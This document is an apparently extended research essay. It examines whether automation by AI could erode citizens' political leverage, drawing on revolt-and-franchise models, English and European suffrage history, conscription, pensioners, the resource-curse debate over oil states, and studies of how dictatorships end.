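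Suppose the elite offers the citizens 15 a year. With 55 they would be better off than after a revolt, provided they got it every year. But a revolt is possible only at certain moments, such as after a bad harvest or a lost war, so the elite may later stop paying. If the citizens think there is only an even chance that the payments will continue, the offer is worth 7.5 to them. That brings them to 47.5, which is less than they would get from a revolt, so they revolt. If the elite gives them the vote, they can set the tax themselves and be sure of the 15. The elite keeps 45 and avoids losing everything.

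The model implies, surprisingly, that people who can often threaten revolt may get money instead of votes, because the elite knows it will soon face them again and so has to keep paying. Suppose that in the example the elite pays the 15 only in years when a revolt is possible, and that citizens value each year at 90% of the one before. Then payments alone prevent a revolt if the threat returns in at least 63% of years. The exact cut-off may not be reliable, because *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the model, points out that Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the proposition it comes from.

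Acemoglu and Robinson use this implication to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got pensions and health insurance from Chancellor Bismarck in the 1880s but no parliamentary government until 1918. The explanation is a little too neat, since German men over 25 could already vote in national elections, a broader franchise than Britain's. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the vote gave ordinary Germans little power, because parliament could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled how villagers voted.

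Better evidence comes from Russia, where the Tsar created elected local councils in 1864. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and three co-authors found in 2018 that peasants received fewer council seats in districts where they had rebelled more often over the previous decade.

### How automation would change the calculation

In a later version of the model, the citizens' share of income is the labour share. By that crude measure, the American elite's share has risen since the 1980s. Automation that raised that share further would make revolt more attractive. But automation might also increase what a revolt would destroy, for example if foreign owners switched off the software.

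The outcome depends on which of the two shares rises more:

| Out of a national income of 100 | Before automation | After, if a revolt destroys 50 | After, if a revolt destroys 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite's income | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Citizens' income | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Citizens' income after a revolt | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| Least the elite must hand over to prevent one | 10 | 30 | 0 |

In the middle column, displaced people have more bargaining power than before. In the last column they have none, and the elite can leave them with 20 indefinitely. Economic growth would not change this, because if total income doubled, every figure in the table would double and the comparisons would stay the same.

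A revolt might also destroy less than before, because machines might go on producing for whoever held the passwords, whereas skilled workers can flee or refuse to cooperate. Nobody knows which is more likely. The model also leaves out how hard it is to get people to join a revolt. That difficulty is one reason the rise in the American elite's share has not made a revolt more likely.

The elite can also respond with force. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that repression damages factories and trade more than farmland, because industry relies on skilled people and networks of suppliers. This makes industrialists more willing than landowners to accept democracy. An automated economy might need fewer skilled people and so suffer less from a crackdown. The owners of AI would then have interests more like those of landowners.

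The same reasoning applies to existing democracies. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), voters' power to redistribute gives the elite a motive for a coup. In the example, an elite with an income of 60 that pays 15 in tax keeps 45. A coup that destroyed 30% of its income would leave it with 42, so it accepts democracy. After automation, an elite with 80 that pays 30 in tax keeps 50, but the same coup would leave it with 56, so it would gain from one.

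### Riots and the Reform Act of 1832

The best test of the theory involves English labourers who were losing their work to threshing machines. They broke the machines in the autumn of 1830, and in 1832 Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which widened the right to vote for the first time in nearly two centuries. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

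Politicians may say such things whether or not they are frightened, so Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, looked at how people voted. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Most took place between the 1830 and 1831 elections. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reform, which Grey's Whig party supported and the Tories opposed.

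Each additional riot nearby raised the Whigs' share of a constituency's seats by about 0.47 percentage points, after accounting for how Whig the constituency had been before. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which implies a gain of about 4.5 points. The Whigs' overall share rose by 13.7 points, so the riots would explain roughly a third of the rise. Aidt and Franck put the figure at about half.

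The riots had no significant relationship with the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. This suggests that they did not simply break out in places that already leaned towards reform. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no difference, so voters seem to have reacted to what they saw for themselves. Because the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, Aidt and Franck also used walking time from Sevenoaks as an instrumental variable. Both this method and a comparison of matched constituencies gave estimates two to five times larger. Sevenoaks is close to London, which was also a source of political news and ideas, but the result held when they accounted for each constituency's links to the capital.

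The riots had less effect inside Parliament. In March 1831 the House of Commons had approved the bill by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied how each member voted and found that peaceful campaigning, mass support for reform and members' own political interests all played an important part. Unrest in towns had some influence, but the riots in the countryside did not.

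The Act increased the electorate from 2 or 3% of the English population to between 4 and 6%, but it gave the labourers nothing. They had not asked for the vote, and the new voters were mostly men with property, whom the Whigs had wanted to include long before the riots. Workers whose labour was becoming less useful had therefore frightened voters into sharing power with a different group. If displaced workers rioted today, a nervous government might similarly make concessions to the groups it still needed.

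### Revolutions abroad and strikes at home

A recession can cause both riots and reform, so a link between the two doesn't show that riots led to reform. To get around this problem, the economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen used revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened each European elite felt. Their 2014 study of the years 1820 to 1938 found that countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions nearby. For example, reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the French and German uprisings of 1848, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. But a revolution abroad can inspire reformers as well as frighten rulers, and the method cannot fully separate these effects.

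Protest also often failed. Aidt and Jensen concede, in a column they helped write for Democratic Audit, that most countries had large demonstrations that produced no obvious reform. In 1842 the Chartists, a British workers' movement for the vote, presented a petition with more than three million signatures. Parliament rejected it, and urban working men did not get the vote until 1867.

Strikes are a more direct test of whether being needed brings power. In April 1893 Belgian workers held a general strike for the vote, and within days parliament had granted it to all adult men, though richer and better educated men got extra votes. In 1902 workers struck again to end the extra votes and failed. They were no less needed in 1902, so being needed did not alone decide the result.

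The political scientists Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig recorded which social groups dominated protest movements around the world between 1900 and 2006. Democracy was more likely to follow when industrial workers led the movement, and the evidence for the urban middle classes was weaker. Elites may have given way because they needed industrial workers, who could stop production. But these workers also had unions and shared workplaces, so their ability to organise could explain the result just as well.

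A study of Sweden comes closer to isolating the effect of leverage. Between the 1860s and the First World War, about a quarter of Sweden's population emigrated, mostly to the United States. Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz compared places where severe frosts in the 1860s set off early emigration with places without such frosts, accounting for the distance to a port. Where more people had left, those who stayed joined unions, went on strike and voted more, and received more welfare spending. Their local governments were also more likely to adopt representative institutions.

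When workers could credibly threaten to leave, employers and officials had to treat them better. AI would have the opposite effect because it would give employers an alternative to workers.

### Mass armies and the vote

Another version of the argument is that rulers gave people rights in exchange for military service. In 1918, after millions had served in the First World War, Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 and many women over 30. During the Vietnam War, Americans argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and in 1971 the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18.

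In 2014 Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied why rulers needed so many soldiers, using the army sizes of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew much larger in the nineteenth century, when railways made it possible to move and feed them, and shrank in the late twentieth, when precise long-range weapons made large numbers of infantry less useful. The study doesn't measure voting rights, but it shows that technology can create and then remove a state's need for its people as soldiers within about a century.

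Other work by Scheve and Stasavage partly fills this gap. They found that countries that mobilised mass armies in the world wars taxed the rich much more heavily than those that did not. They argue that when ordinary men were risking their lives, governments had to show that the rich were sacrificing something too.

The link between armies and the vote itself is looser. Prussia conscripted men from 1814 but still weighted votes by wealth a century later. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874, three decades before it had a parliament. Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden stayed out of the First World War but widened the vote during or just after it.

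The end of conscription is a bigger problem for the leverage argument. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither has taken the vote away from anyone as a result. Top tax rates did fall steeply in both countries from the 1980s, as one would expect from Scheve and Stasavage's theory. So when ordinary citizens lost their military usefulness, they may have lost some influence over policy while keeping their formal rights. But both governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers, so this experience would be a poor guide if AI removed every kind of usefulness at once.

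### Other explanations for the vote

If elites gave people the vote for reasons unrelated to need or fear, losing economic usefulness would be less dangerous for them. Acemoglu and Robinson consider several such reasons and reject them, based mostly on evidence from four countries.

One explanation is that parties extended the vote to win elections, but Britain's 1867 reform fits it poorly. That year the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed a reform more generous than the Liberal one he had just helped to defeat. His party's support was in the countryside, but his Act enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties. The Conservatives lost the election the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that both parties saw reform as inevitable, and that Disraeli wanted to control its terms. The Hyde Park riots of 1866 and a sharp recession had made reform seem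 inevitable.

Enlightenment arguments for equality are another possible explanation for the extension of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that educated Europeans had been reading these arguments since the eighteenth century, so the arguments cannot explain why Britain and France extended the vote decades before Sweden. This shows that ideas were not enough by themselves, but people who demanded the vote still needed a reason to think they were entitled to it.

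Elites were also divided. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of Britain's elite gained from a larger electorate. Politicians could win a few votes with favours, but to win thousands they had to offer services such as sewers and clean water, which growing cities badly needed. Ansell and Samuels think the push for a larger electorate came from newly rich groups who feared that the old rulers would take their property.

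Daniel Treisman concluded in 2020 that in about two-thirds of democratic transitions since 1800, rulers who had not meant to give up power lost control through mistakes, such as calling an election they wrongly expected to win.

Women's suffrage fits the theory worst, as Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge. They suggest that women gained the vote as they entered paid work, which would fit the leverage argument. But French women first voted in 1945, although France had one of Europe's highest rates of female employment. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when few of them had paid jobs. Adam Przeworski, who compiled a worldwide history of voting rights, concluded in 2009 that unrest explains most extensions of the vote to poorer men, while parties gave women the vote when they expected to benefit from it.

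Several of these explanations can be true at once. The threat of revolt appears to have been a major reason poorer men gained the vote in Europe, and a minor reason elsewhere. There is less evidence that elites shared power because they needed ordinary people than because they feared them.

### Voters who do not work

Pensioners are the most obvious problem for the idea that political power depends on economic usefulness. Most do no paid work, pay less income tax than they did when they worked, and will never be soldiers. Yet rich countries spend about 8% of national income on public pensions on average, and governments are notoriously afraid of cutting them. Since 2011 British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by at least as much as prices or average earnings, whichever rises more. In the 2020 American presidential election, about three-quarters of people aged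 65 to 74 voted, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24.

This shows that votes can protect people who have no labour to withhold. But pensioners have advantages that a displaced population might lack. They paid into the system for decades, so others think they have earned their income. Today's workers expect to retire, and many have parents who would otherwise need their help. A government that took away pensioners' votes would therefore also face opposition from their children, who still work. None of this would protect a 25-year-old who had never had a job in a country where few other people had one.

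Democracies have denied people the vote because they depended on the state. Until 1918 British law barred people who had recently received poor relief from voting, and several American states had similar rules well into the twentieth century. Supporters argued that someone living on public money had no independent will and should not decide how to spend other people's taxes. But these rules affected a small and despised minority, and both countries abandoned them as the right to vote spread. Taking the vote from half the population would be much harder, since those people could vote against it.

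Political rights also partly sustain themselves. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, found that places that gained seats in Parliament in 1832 later sent more petitions, partly because more local organisations sprang up, and that losing representation had the opposite effect. Voters who already have parties, courts and associations start from a much stronger position than labourers did in 1830. This slows any loss of power, but past a certain point the loss would speed up, because people who saw that petitions no longer worked would stop organising them.

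### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Kulveit and colleagues' by a different method. Von Knebel, of the Institute for Law and AI, reviewed competing explanations for why democracies arose and lasted, then asked which of the supporting conditions AI would weaken. Von Knebel concluded that the greatest threats are the automation of work and rising inequality, with automated armies and cheaper repression contributing. Ranking job automation above automated armies is useful, but the ranking is only as reliable as the theories behind it, which are disputed.

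*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has proposed a similar scenario, assume that technical progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. The objection is fair, because AI companies need customers, electricity and permission to build, and a society in which millions were losing their livelihoods could withhold all three. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a country that stopped would fall behind its competitors. The strength of that reply depends on whether the leading countries could agree to slow down together.

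Wiblin raised a simpler objection in the interview with Duvenaud. If people own all the AI systems, the profits go to people, who should end up richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once ruled absolutely became figureheads. Duvenaud admitted having no conclusive argument that the same would happen to human owners. The comparison also partly supports Wiblin, because the aristocrats lost their dominance over more than a century and most remained rich. But his objection doesn't apply to the majority, who own very little.

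Wiblin also suggested that people without jobs would have more time to protest than anyone before them, and would have AI to help. Duvenaud agreed, and thinks this is why governments would restrict their freedom. A state can tolerate occasional road blockades while most people have to be at work, but perhaps not if a third of the population could join in every day. The state would also lose less from a crackdown, because it would no longer need people to move about freely and do their jobs.

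Both of them may overestimate the protesters. The unemployed of Marienthal had all day to organise, but they took less part in clubs and read newspapers less. If most displaced people behaved this way, governments would have little reason to crack down, and citizens could lose influence because they had stopped trying to use it. They could still vote, though, and a party could mobilise them, as the Nazis did with many non-voters in 1932.

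Unrest by people losing their work helped to extend the vote in England in 1832, but the wider claim that people gain political power when elites need them is an extrapolation from strikes, emigration and wars. The idea that a democracy would stop answering to citizens because it no longer needs them is speculative.

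## What do oil-funded states show about governments that do not need their citizens' taxes?

Every state so far has needed its people for something, which makes it hard to test the idea that rulers share power only with people they need. But some states have needed them much less than others. A government that sells oil can pay for an army and a civil service without taxing wages, and political scientists have studied such governments for more than fifty years.

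### The intelligence curse

Many countries rich in oil or minerals have grown slowly and been badly governed, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, predict that AI will have a similar effect on the countries that adopt it. In their account, governments look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the government's hold on power. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. An oil-funded government needs only wells, pipelines and ports to raise money. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, building schools would bring the government little extra revenue.

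Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to prepare their people for other work. AI, however, keeps improving and might also replace the officials and soldiers whom oil states still need.

The argument needs several assumptions:

- AI can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can. Drago and Laine expect junior office jobs to go first, and accept that regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow this down.
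- Governments can collect most of their revenue from AI companies, without the cooperation of the wider population.
- Governments invest in people mainly because it pays, and would stop if it stopped paying.
- Votes, courts and protest cannot force them to continue.
- A country that spent its AI revenue on its people would fall behind rivals that spent theirs on more AI.

Oil-funded states provide evidence on whether governments neglect people they do not tax and whether voters and courts can prevent this, but not on how much work AI will take over.

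### How oil money might keep rulers in power

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil and hardly taxes its citizens. Researchers have proposed three main ways this could protect a ruler.

The first is low taxation. Many historians think that early English and French parliaments gained influence because kings needed their consent to raise taxes. A ruler with oil money does not need that consent, and people who pay no taxes may feel less entitled to ask how the government spends its money. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, sum up the idea in a reversed slogan, "no representation without taxation".

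Rulers can also buy support with public jobs, cheap fuel and free housing. Some use the money to make businesses, charities and unions dependent on the state, so that no independent group can organise an opposition.

Finally, oil money can pay for repression. People in an oil state may want democracy as much as anyone else, but they face a better-funded army and secret police.

If low taxes keep people quiet, displaced workers might demand less of their government because they no longer pay income tax. If government spending matters more, they would receive an income but have little political influence. Only repression would leave them with both less income and less influence.

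### Does oil hold back democracy?

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) was the first careful statistical test. It compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10, accounting for each country's income, Muslim population, OECD membership and democracy rating five years earlier. Depending on oil as heavily as Kuwait, Angola or Nigeria lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and pays them directly, while oil revenue goes to the state and oil fields employ few people.

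Oil did less damage to democracy in richer countries. Ross estimates that a new field exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per head was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Ross found some support for all three mechanisms, but none explained much of oil's effect. Governments that relied more on taxing people and companies became more democratic, and accounting for this shrank the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Accounting for government spending shrank it by 7%, and for military spending by 6%. The link between taxes and democracy disappeared within two or three years, which Ross interprets to mean that people respond to a tax rise at once or not at all.

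A more serious problem is that Ross mostly compared countries with each other, and countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil. When he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reports in a footnote.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their challenge on this weakness. They used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic, or fail to become more so, as its oil income grows. They found no such pattern across 163 countries. Among 53 countries that depended on oil or minerals, they saw signs of a resource curse in only eight. In 19 others, democracy and resource income had risen together.

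Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion about recent decades. One of their two objections was that Haber and Menaldo had compared each of the 53 countries only with its own past. As an invented example, suppose the average oil state rose from 20 to 35 on a 100-point democracy scale while the average state without oil rose from 20 to 60. Oil states would have become more democratic on average, yet oil might still have held them back.

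Their other objection was that a theory about rich governments doesn't apply well to most of the 200 years in the data, which come from before anyone drilled for oil or from a period when foreign companies had the money. Before the 1970s, seven Western companies dominated the world's oil trade and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced through better contracts. According to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

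When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, they found that oil clearly hindered democracy after that date but not before it. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without substantial oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it, and five times as often as the countries with the most oil.

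The estimated effect depends heavily on the year chosen for the break. With a break in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points for a break in 1984. A result that varies this much with a four-year shift deserves some caution. Both estimates may also be too low, because the method averages over democracies and dictatorships. Several other studies have found that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on existing democracies.

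Later research has not settled the dispute. Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016), in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, studied up to 61 oil producers from 1974 to 2008 and found that oil had no reliable long-run effect on three ratings of democracy, even after 1980. But their method cannot use data from countries whose rating never changes, so for one of the ratings they left out nine countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where the theory predicts unchanging dictatorship. They also describe a 2014 review by the political scientist Anar Ahmadov, which pooled 29 earlier studies and found a small negative effect overall, a larger one in the Middle East and North Africa, and a positive one in Latin America.

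Smith and Waldner go further and argue that any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think survivorship bias makes these cases misleading. Oil helped several tiny monarchies survive as independent countries, while larger neighbours absorbed similar principalities without oil. The data therefore lack the cases needed for a fair comparison. When Smith and Waldner corrected for this, they found no evidence of a curse.

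The most direct evidence that oil money affects how democratic governments are comes from countries whose oil output began to decline. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries from ten years before their oil output per person peaked to twenty years after. Before the peak, their democracy ratings moved in line with those of other oil producers. Fifteen years after it, their ratings were about 9 percentage points above the trend, and about 13 points above it in countries whose output peaked after 1980.

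The order of events also fits the theory. Government revenue started falling a year after the peak, and after ten years it was lower by about 10% of national income. Electoral competition and protests for democracy increased over the first six or seven years. Violence by government agents fell only after about ten years. Some other event could explain these changes, but it would have had to coincide with the peaks in many countries and different decades. Even so, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

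Researchers still disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic in general, but there is better evidence that it helps existing dictatorships last. Schmoll and Swenson draw the same distinction in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*. By analogy, income from AI would be most dangerous for people who already live under dictators.

### Do people who pay tax demand more from their government?

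Several experiments have tested, on a small scale, whether taxation itself makes people more demanding.

The best-known experiment took place in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the provincial government began collecting property tax door to door in 2016. Few residents had ever been asked to pay formal taxes. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, randomly chose which of 356 neighbourhoods the collectors would visit. In a World Bank blog post, Weigel put the tax at about $2 per household, roughly a typical day's income. In the neighbourhoods the collectors visited, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere.

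Weigel then measured the share of people who came to public meetings with the government or handed in an evaluation of its work. This share was about 5 percentage points, or 31%, higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, which implies a rise from about 16% to 21%. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income, and people in taxed neighbourhoods spent 43% more on it than others. They also came to believe that the government had more money, wasted or lost less of it, and had a greater duty to provide public services.

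Only about one owner in nine paid, so many of the people who became more active had probably paid nothing. Being asked to pay may have been enough, because it showed that the government existed and had money to spend. If so, sending everyone a monthly payment might also make citizens more attentive to their government, even though they were not funding it.

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, compared how 1,863 people in Indonesia responded to government money from taxes and from windfalls such as natural resources. The test was part of a public awareness campaign about government budgets. People were more willing to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes, according to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*. Another team reran the analysis on Paler's data and reproduced seven of the eight claims they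 checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a register of replications.

The source of a government's money may matter less than whether people think of the money as theirs. Alvarado et al. (2024) tested this with a survey in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies, varying the source of the budget and how strongly the survey encouraged people to see it as their own. It was easier to make people feel they owned tax revenue than mining revenue, but many hardly knew that they paid taxes, which weakened the feeling. Governments funded by AI income could try to create a sense of ownership, for example by paying every citizen a dividend and calling it a share of the country's profits.

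Weigel's experiment measured only the response to a first tax campaign in a poor and fragile state. ICTD, a research centre on taxation, asks whether the effect would wear off as people got used to paying. Ross's finding that the link between taxes and democracy fades within a few years suggests that it might. None of these experiments tested what happens when people who have paid taxes for decades stop paying them, as they would under displacement. Pensioners in rich countries did not become politically passive when they stopped paying tax on wages, although they still pay tax on what they buy.

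### Norway, the Gulf monarchies and Venezuela

Norway, the Gulf monarchies and Venezuela have all earned very large sums from oil, with very different political results.

When Norway found a major oil field in 1969, it had been an independent democracy for more than sixty years, with honest officials, independent courts and a free press. Since the 1990s it has put its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and governments normally spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year. In early 2025 the fund held more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. Drago and Laine treat Norway as the main example of a country that escaped the resource curse by governing well.

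But Norway is a democracy that has never stopped taxing its citizens, so it does not show how a government behaves when it can do without their taxes. Oil provides only about 30% of state revenue, most adults work, and the standard rate of tax on purchases is 25%. Norway would be a useful model for countries that set money aside while people still have jobs, but it is a less useful guide to what happens afterwards.

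In the Gulf monarchies, rulers already held power when the oil money arrived. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar had depended on local merchants for revenue and had to listen to them, but listened to them less once oil replaced that income. Saudi Arabia, where oil supplies about three-quarters of state revenue, charges its citizens no income tax on their wages and employs a large share of them. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of new spending, including half a million homes and 60,000 jobs at the ministry that runs the police. That spring, Saudi troops also went into neighbouring Bahrain while Bahrain's government put down protests.

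Gulf states give their citizens schools, hospitals, housing and often a salary, which contradicts the prediction that governments will neglect people they do not tax. These countries may be the best available guide to life in an automated economy, because foreigners do much of the work. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and they have no vote and little prospect of citizenship. If machines did the foreigners' work instead, citizens might go on living much as they do now.

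Gulf citizens lack a way to keep these benefits if the ruler changes his mind. Saudi Arabia introduced a tax on purchases in 2018 and tripled it to 15% in 2020, without giving citizens a vote. Kuwait had the region's strongest elected parliament until 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years. Since then his government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage, and they have lost their right to many benefits as a result.

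Venezuela shows that oil can support a democracy as well as a dictatorship. After 1958 its main parties took turns in office and shared out oil money among their supporters. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued that Venezuela stayed democratic for decades because of its oil. Another political scientist, Thad Dunning, argued that this can happen in very unequal countries because oil revenue lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, which gives the rich less reason to support a coup.

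The arrangement depended on the price of oil, which collapsed in the 1980s. When the government raised fuel prices and bus fares in 1989, riots broke out, and the army and police killed hundreds of people. In 1998 voters elected Hugo Chávez, a former officer who had led a failed coup. He brought the courts and the state oil company under his control. He also spent heavily on the poor during the oil boom that followed, which made him popular. The economy collapsed under his successor, Nicolás Maduro, and more than seven million people left the country. Forty years of democracy did not protect Venezuela from this, perhaps because its parties had relied on handing out oil money instead of building institutions that could survive without it.

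### Why some rulers spend the money on their people

Oil states without democracy also differ greatly in how they treat their people. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both had been very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. Sultan Qaboos of Oman built schools, roads and clinics, and the death rate of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where President Obiang's circle kept most of the money, it fell only from 263 to 109.

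The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that rulers' fear of rebellion explains the difference. Oman was fighting a left-wing rebellion when Qaboos took power in 1970, so he set out to win over the population. Rulers who faced no such threat had less reason to share their oil money. The history of voting rights in Europe fits this argument, since there is clearer evidence that elites made concessions because they feared people than because they needed them.

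Drago and Laine discuss this explanation but doubt that it offers much hope, because a ruler can withdraw benefits once the threat has passed, and AI might make the threat much weaker by helping governments find and stop opponents. Oman's government did not need a financial return from its citizens to educate them, so a poor return would not have to mean neglect. Drago and Laine's argument about investment therefore matters less than whether governments would still have a reason to fear their citizens, either at elections or in the streets.

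The effect of oil money on a government depends partly on the institutions that exist before the money arrives. If a parliament already controls the budget, it will also control the new income, and opposition parties, auditors and journalists will watch how the government spends it, whereas a ruler who already controls the treasury will control the new income himself. The economist Kevin Tsui found that among countries that were initially undemocratic, those that made large oil discoveries were about 10 percentage points lower on a democracy scale than the others about forty years later. He found no such gap among countries that had already been partly democratic.

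Guyana, a poor democracy that started pumping oil in 2019, is a recent test of the theory. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll argue that oil has not transformed the country's politics as the theory predicts. They see serious threats to its democracy, but trace them to ethnic division, a winner-take-all electoral system, and politicians with little commitment to democracy. It is still early, since many of oil's worst effects elsewhere took decades to appear.

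### How income from AI would differ from oil income

| | Oil states since the 1970s | Countries with AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the income | Governments, usually through a state company | Private companies; governments get what they can tax |
| Whether it can move abroad | Oil fields cannot | Data centres cannot easily, but software and profits can |
| How many countries have it | 49 had significant production in 2006 | A few, above all the United States and China |
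| Whether people still work | Most do, many for the state | Possibly only a minority |
| Whether it runs out | Eventually | No, but competition could shrink the profits |

Who owns the oil income may matter most. Andersen and Ross found no oil curse while foreign companies kept most of the money, but found one after governments took it. If AI follows the same pattern, governments that leave the income with companies will not become rentier states. They will depend on those companies instead, and the companies could demand a say in return for their taxes, as merchants and landowners once did. A government that nationalised AI companies, or bought large stakes in them, would have money to pay for relief, but its income would also no longer depend on its citizens. Norway dealt with a similar problem by putting its oil money under parliament's control and limiting how much each government could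 spend.

Governments would also have less bargaining power over AI companies than the oil producers of the 1970s had over oil companies, because AI companies can shift profits and operations, whereas oil wells could be seized and not moved. This makes very rich governments less likely, at least outside the countries where the largest AI companies are based. Governments that had to buy AI from abroad would more likely be short of money than able to do without their citizens' taxes.

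An oil state still depends on workers and soldiers who can turn against it, whereas a government whose economy and army ran on machines would not. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut exports almost to nothing, which helped bring down the Shah within weeks. Iran's revolution also succeeded partly because many soldiers stopped obeying orders. Venezuelan oil workers went on strike against Chávez in 2002, but he outlasted them and dismissed about 18,000.

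Oil has had another safeguard, which is that it eventually becomes scarce or cheap. The countries that became more democratic after their oil output peaked did so as their governments ran out of money. AI has no such peak, but competition could still sharply reduce the profits, as could a move towards free models that anyone can run. The gains would then go to whoever used AI, and a government would find it harder to fund itself from a few large taxpayers.

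Oil money has helped some dictatorships last, and taxing people has made them more active in public life, but applying either finding to AI income is an extrapolation. The idea that AI income would lead an established democracy to neglect its citizens is speculative, since the best-documented oil states with strong institutions have not neglected theirs.

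## What could make the outcome impossible to reverse?

Even rulers with oil money can fall when their workers or soldiers turn against them. AI could make a dictatorship permanent only if it removed the causes that ended earlier ones.

### How long dictatorships last and how they end

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz, lists the 280 dictatorships that held power between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It counts a regime as over only when a different group takes control under different rules about who can lead. By this definition, Egypt's regime survived President Anwar Sadat's assassination in 1981, because Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and changed little. The Shah's regime in Iran ended in 1979, because clerics replaced his circle with their own.

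The median dictatorship lasted 14 years. Military regimes and those in which one man decided almost everything typically lasted eight. In an average year, about 13% of military regimes fell, compared with about 2% of monarchies. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another dictatorship, so countries usually went without democracy for longer than a single regime lasted, typically 23 or 28 years depending on how researchers define democracy.

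Some regimes last far longer. The Soviet Communists ruled for 74 years, China's Communists have ruled for 77, and one family has ruled Oman since the 1740s.

Insiders are the greatest danger to a dictator. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign powers 16.

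These causes often work together. In the Philippines in 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos tried to steal an election, two senior defence officials rebelled, and huge crowds surrounded their camps to protect them. Most of the army then changed sides, and Marcos fled. Argentina's generals gave up power after losing the Falklands War in 1982. No uprising or plot ended the Nazi dictatorship, which lasted until foreign armies destroyed it in 1945.

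A ruler's death can also make political change possible. Spain held free elections less than two years after Francisco Franco died in 1975. But Geddes and colleagues found that regimes survive the fall of their leader about half the time.

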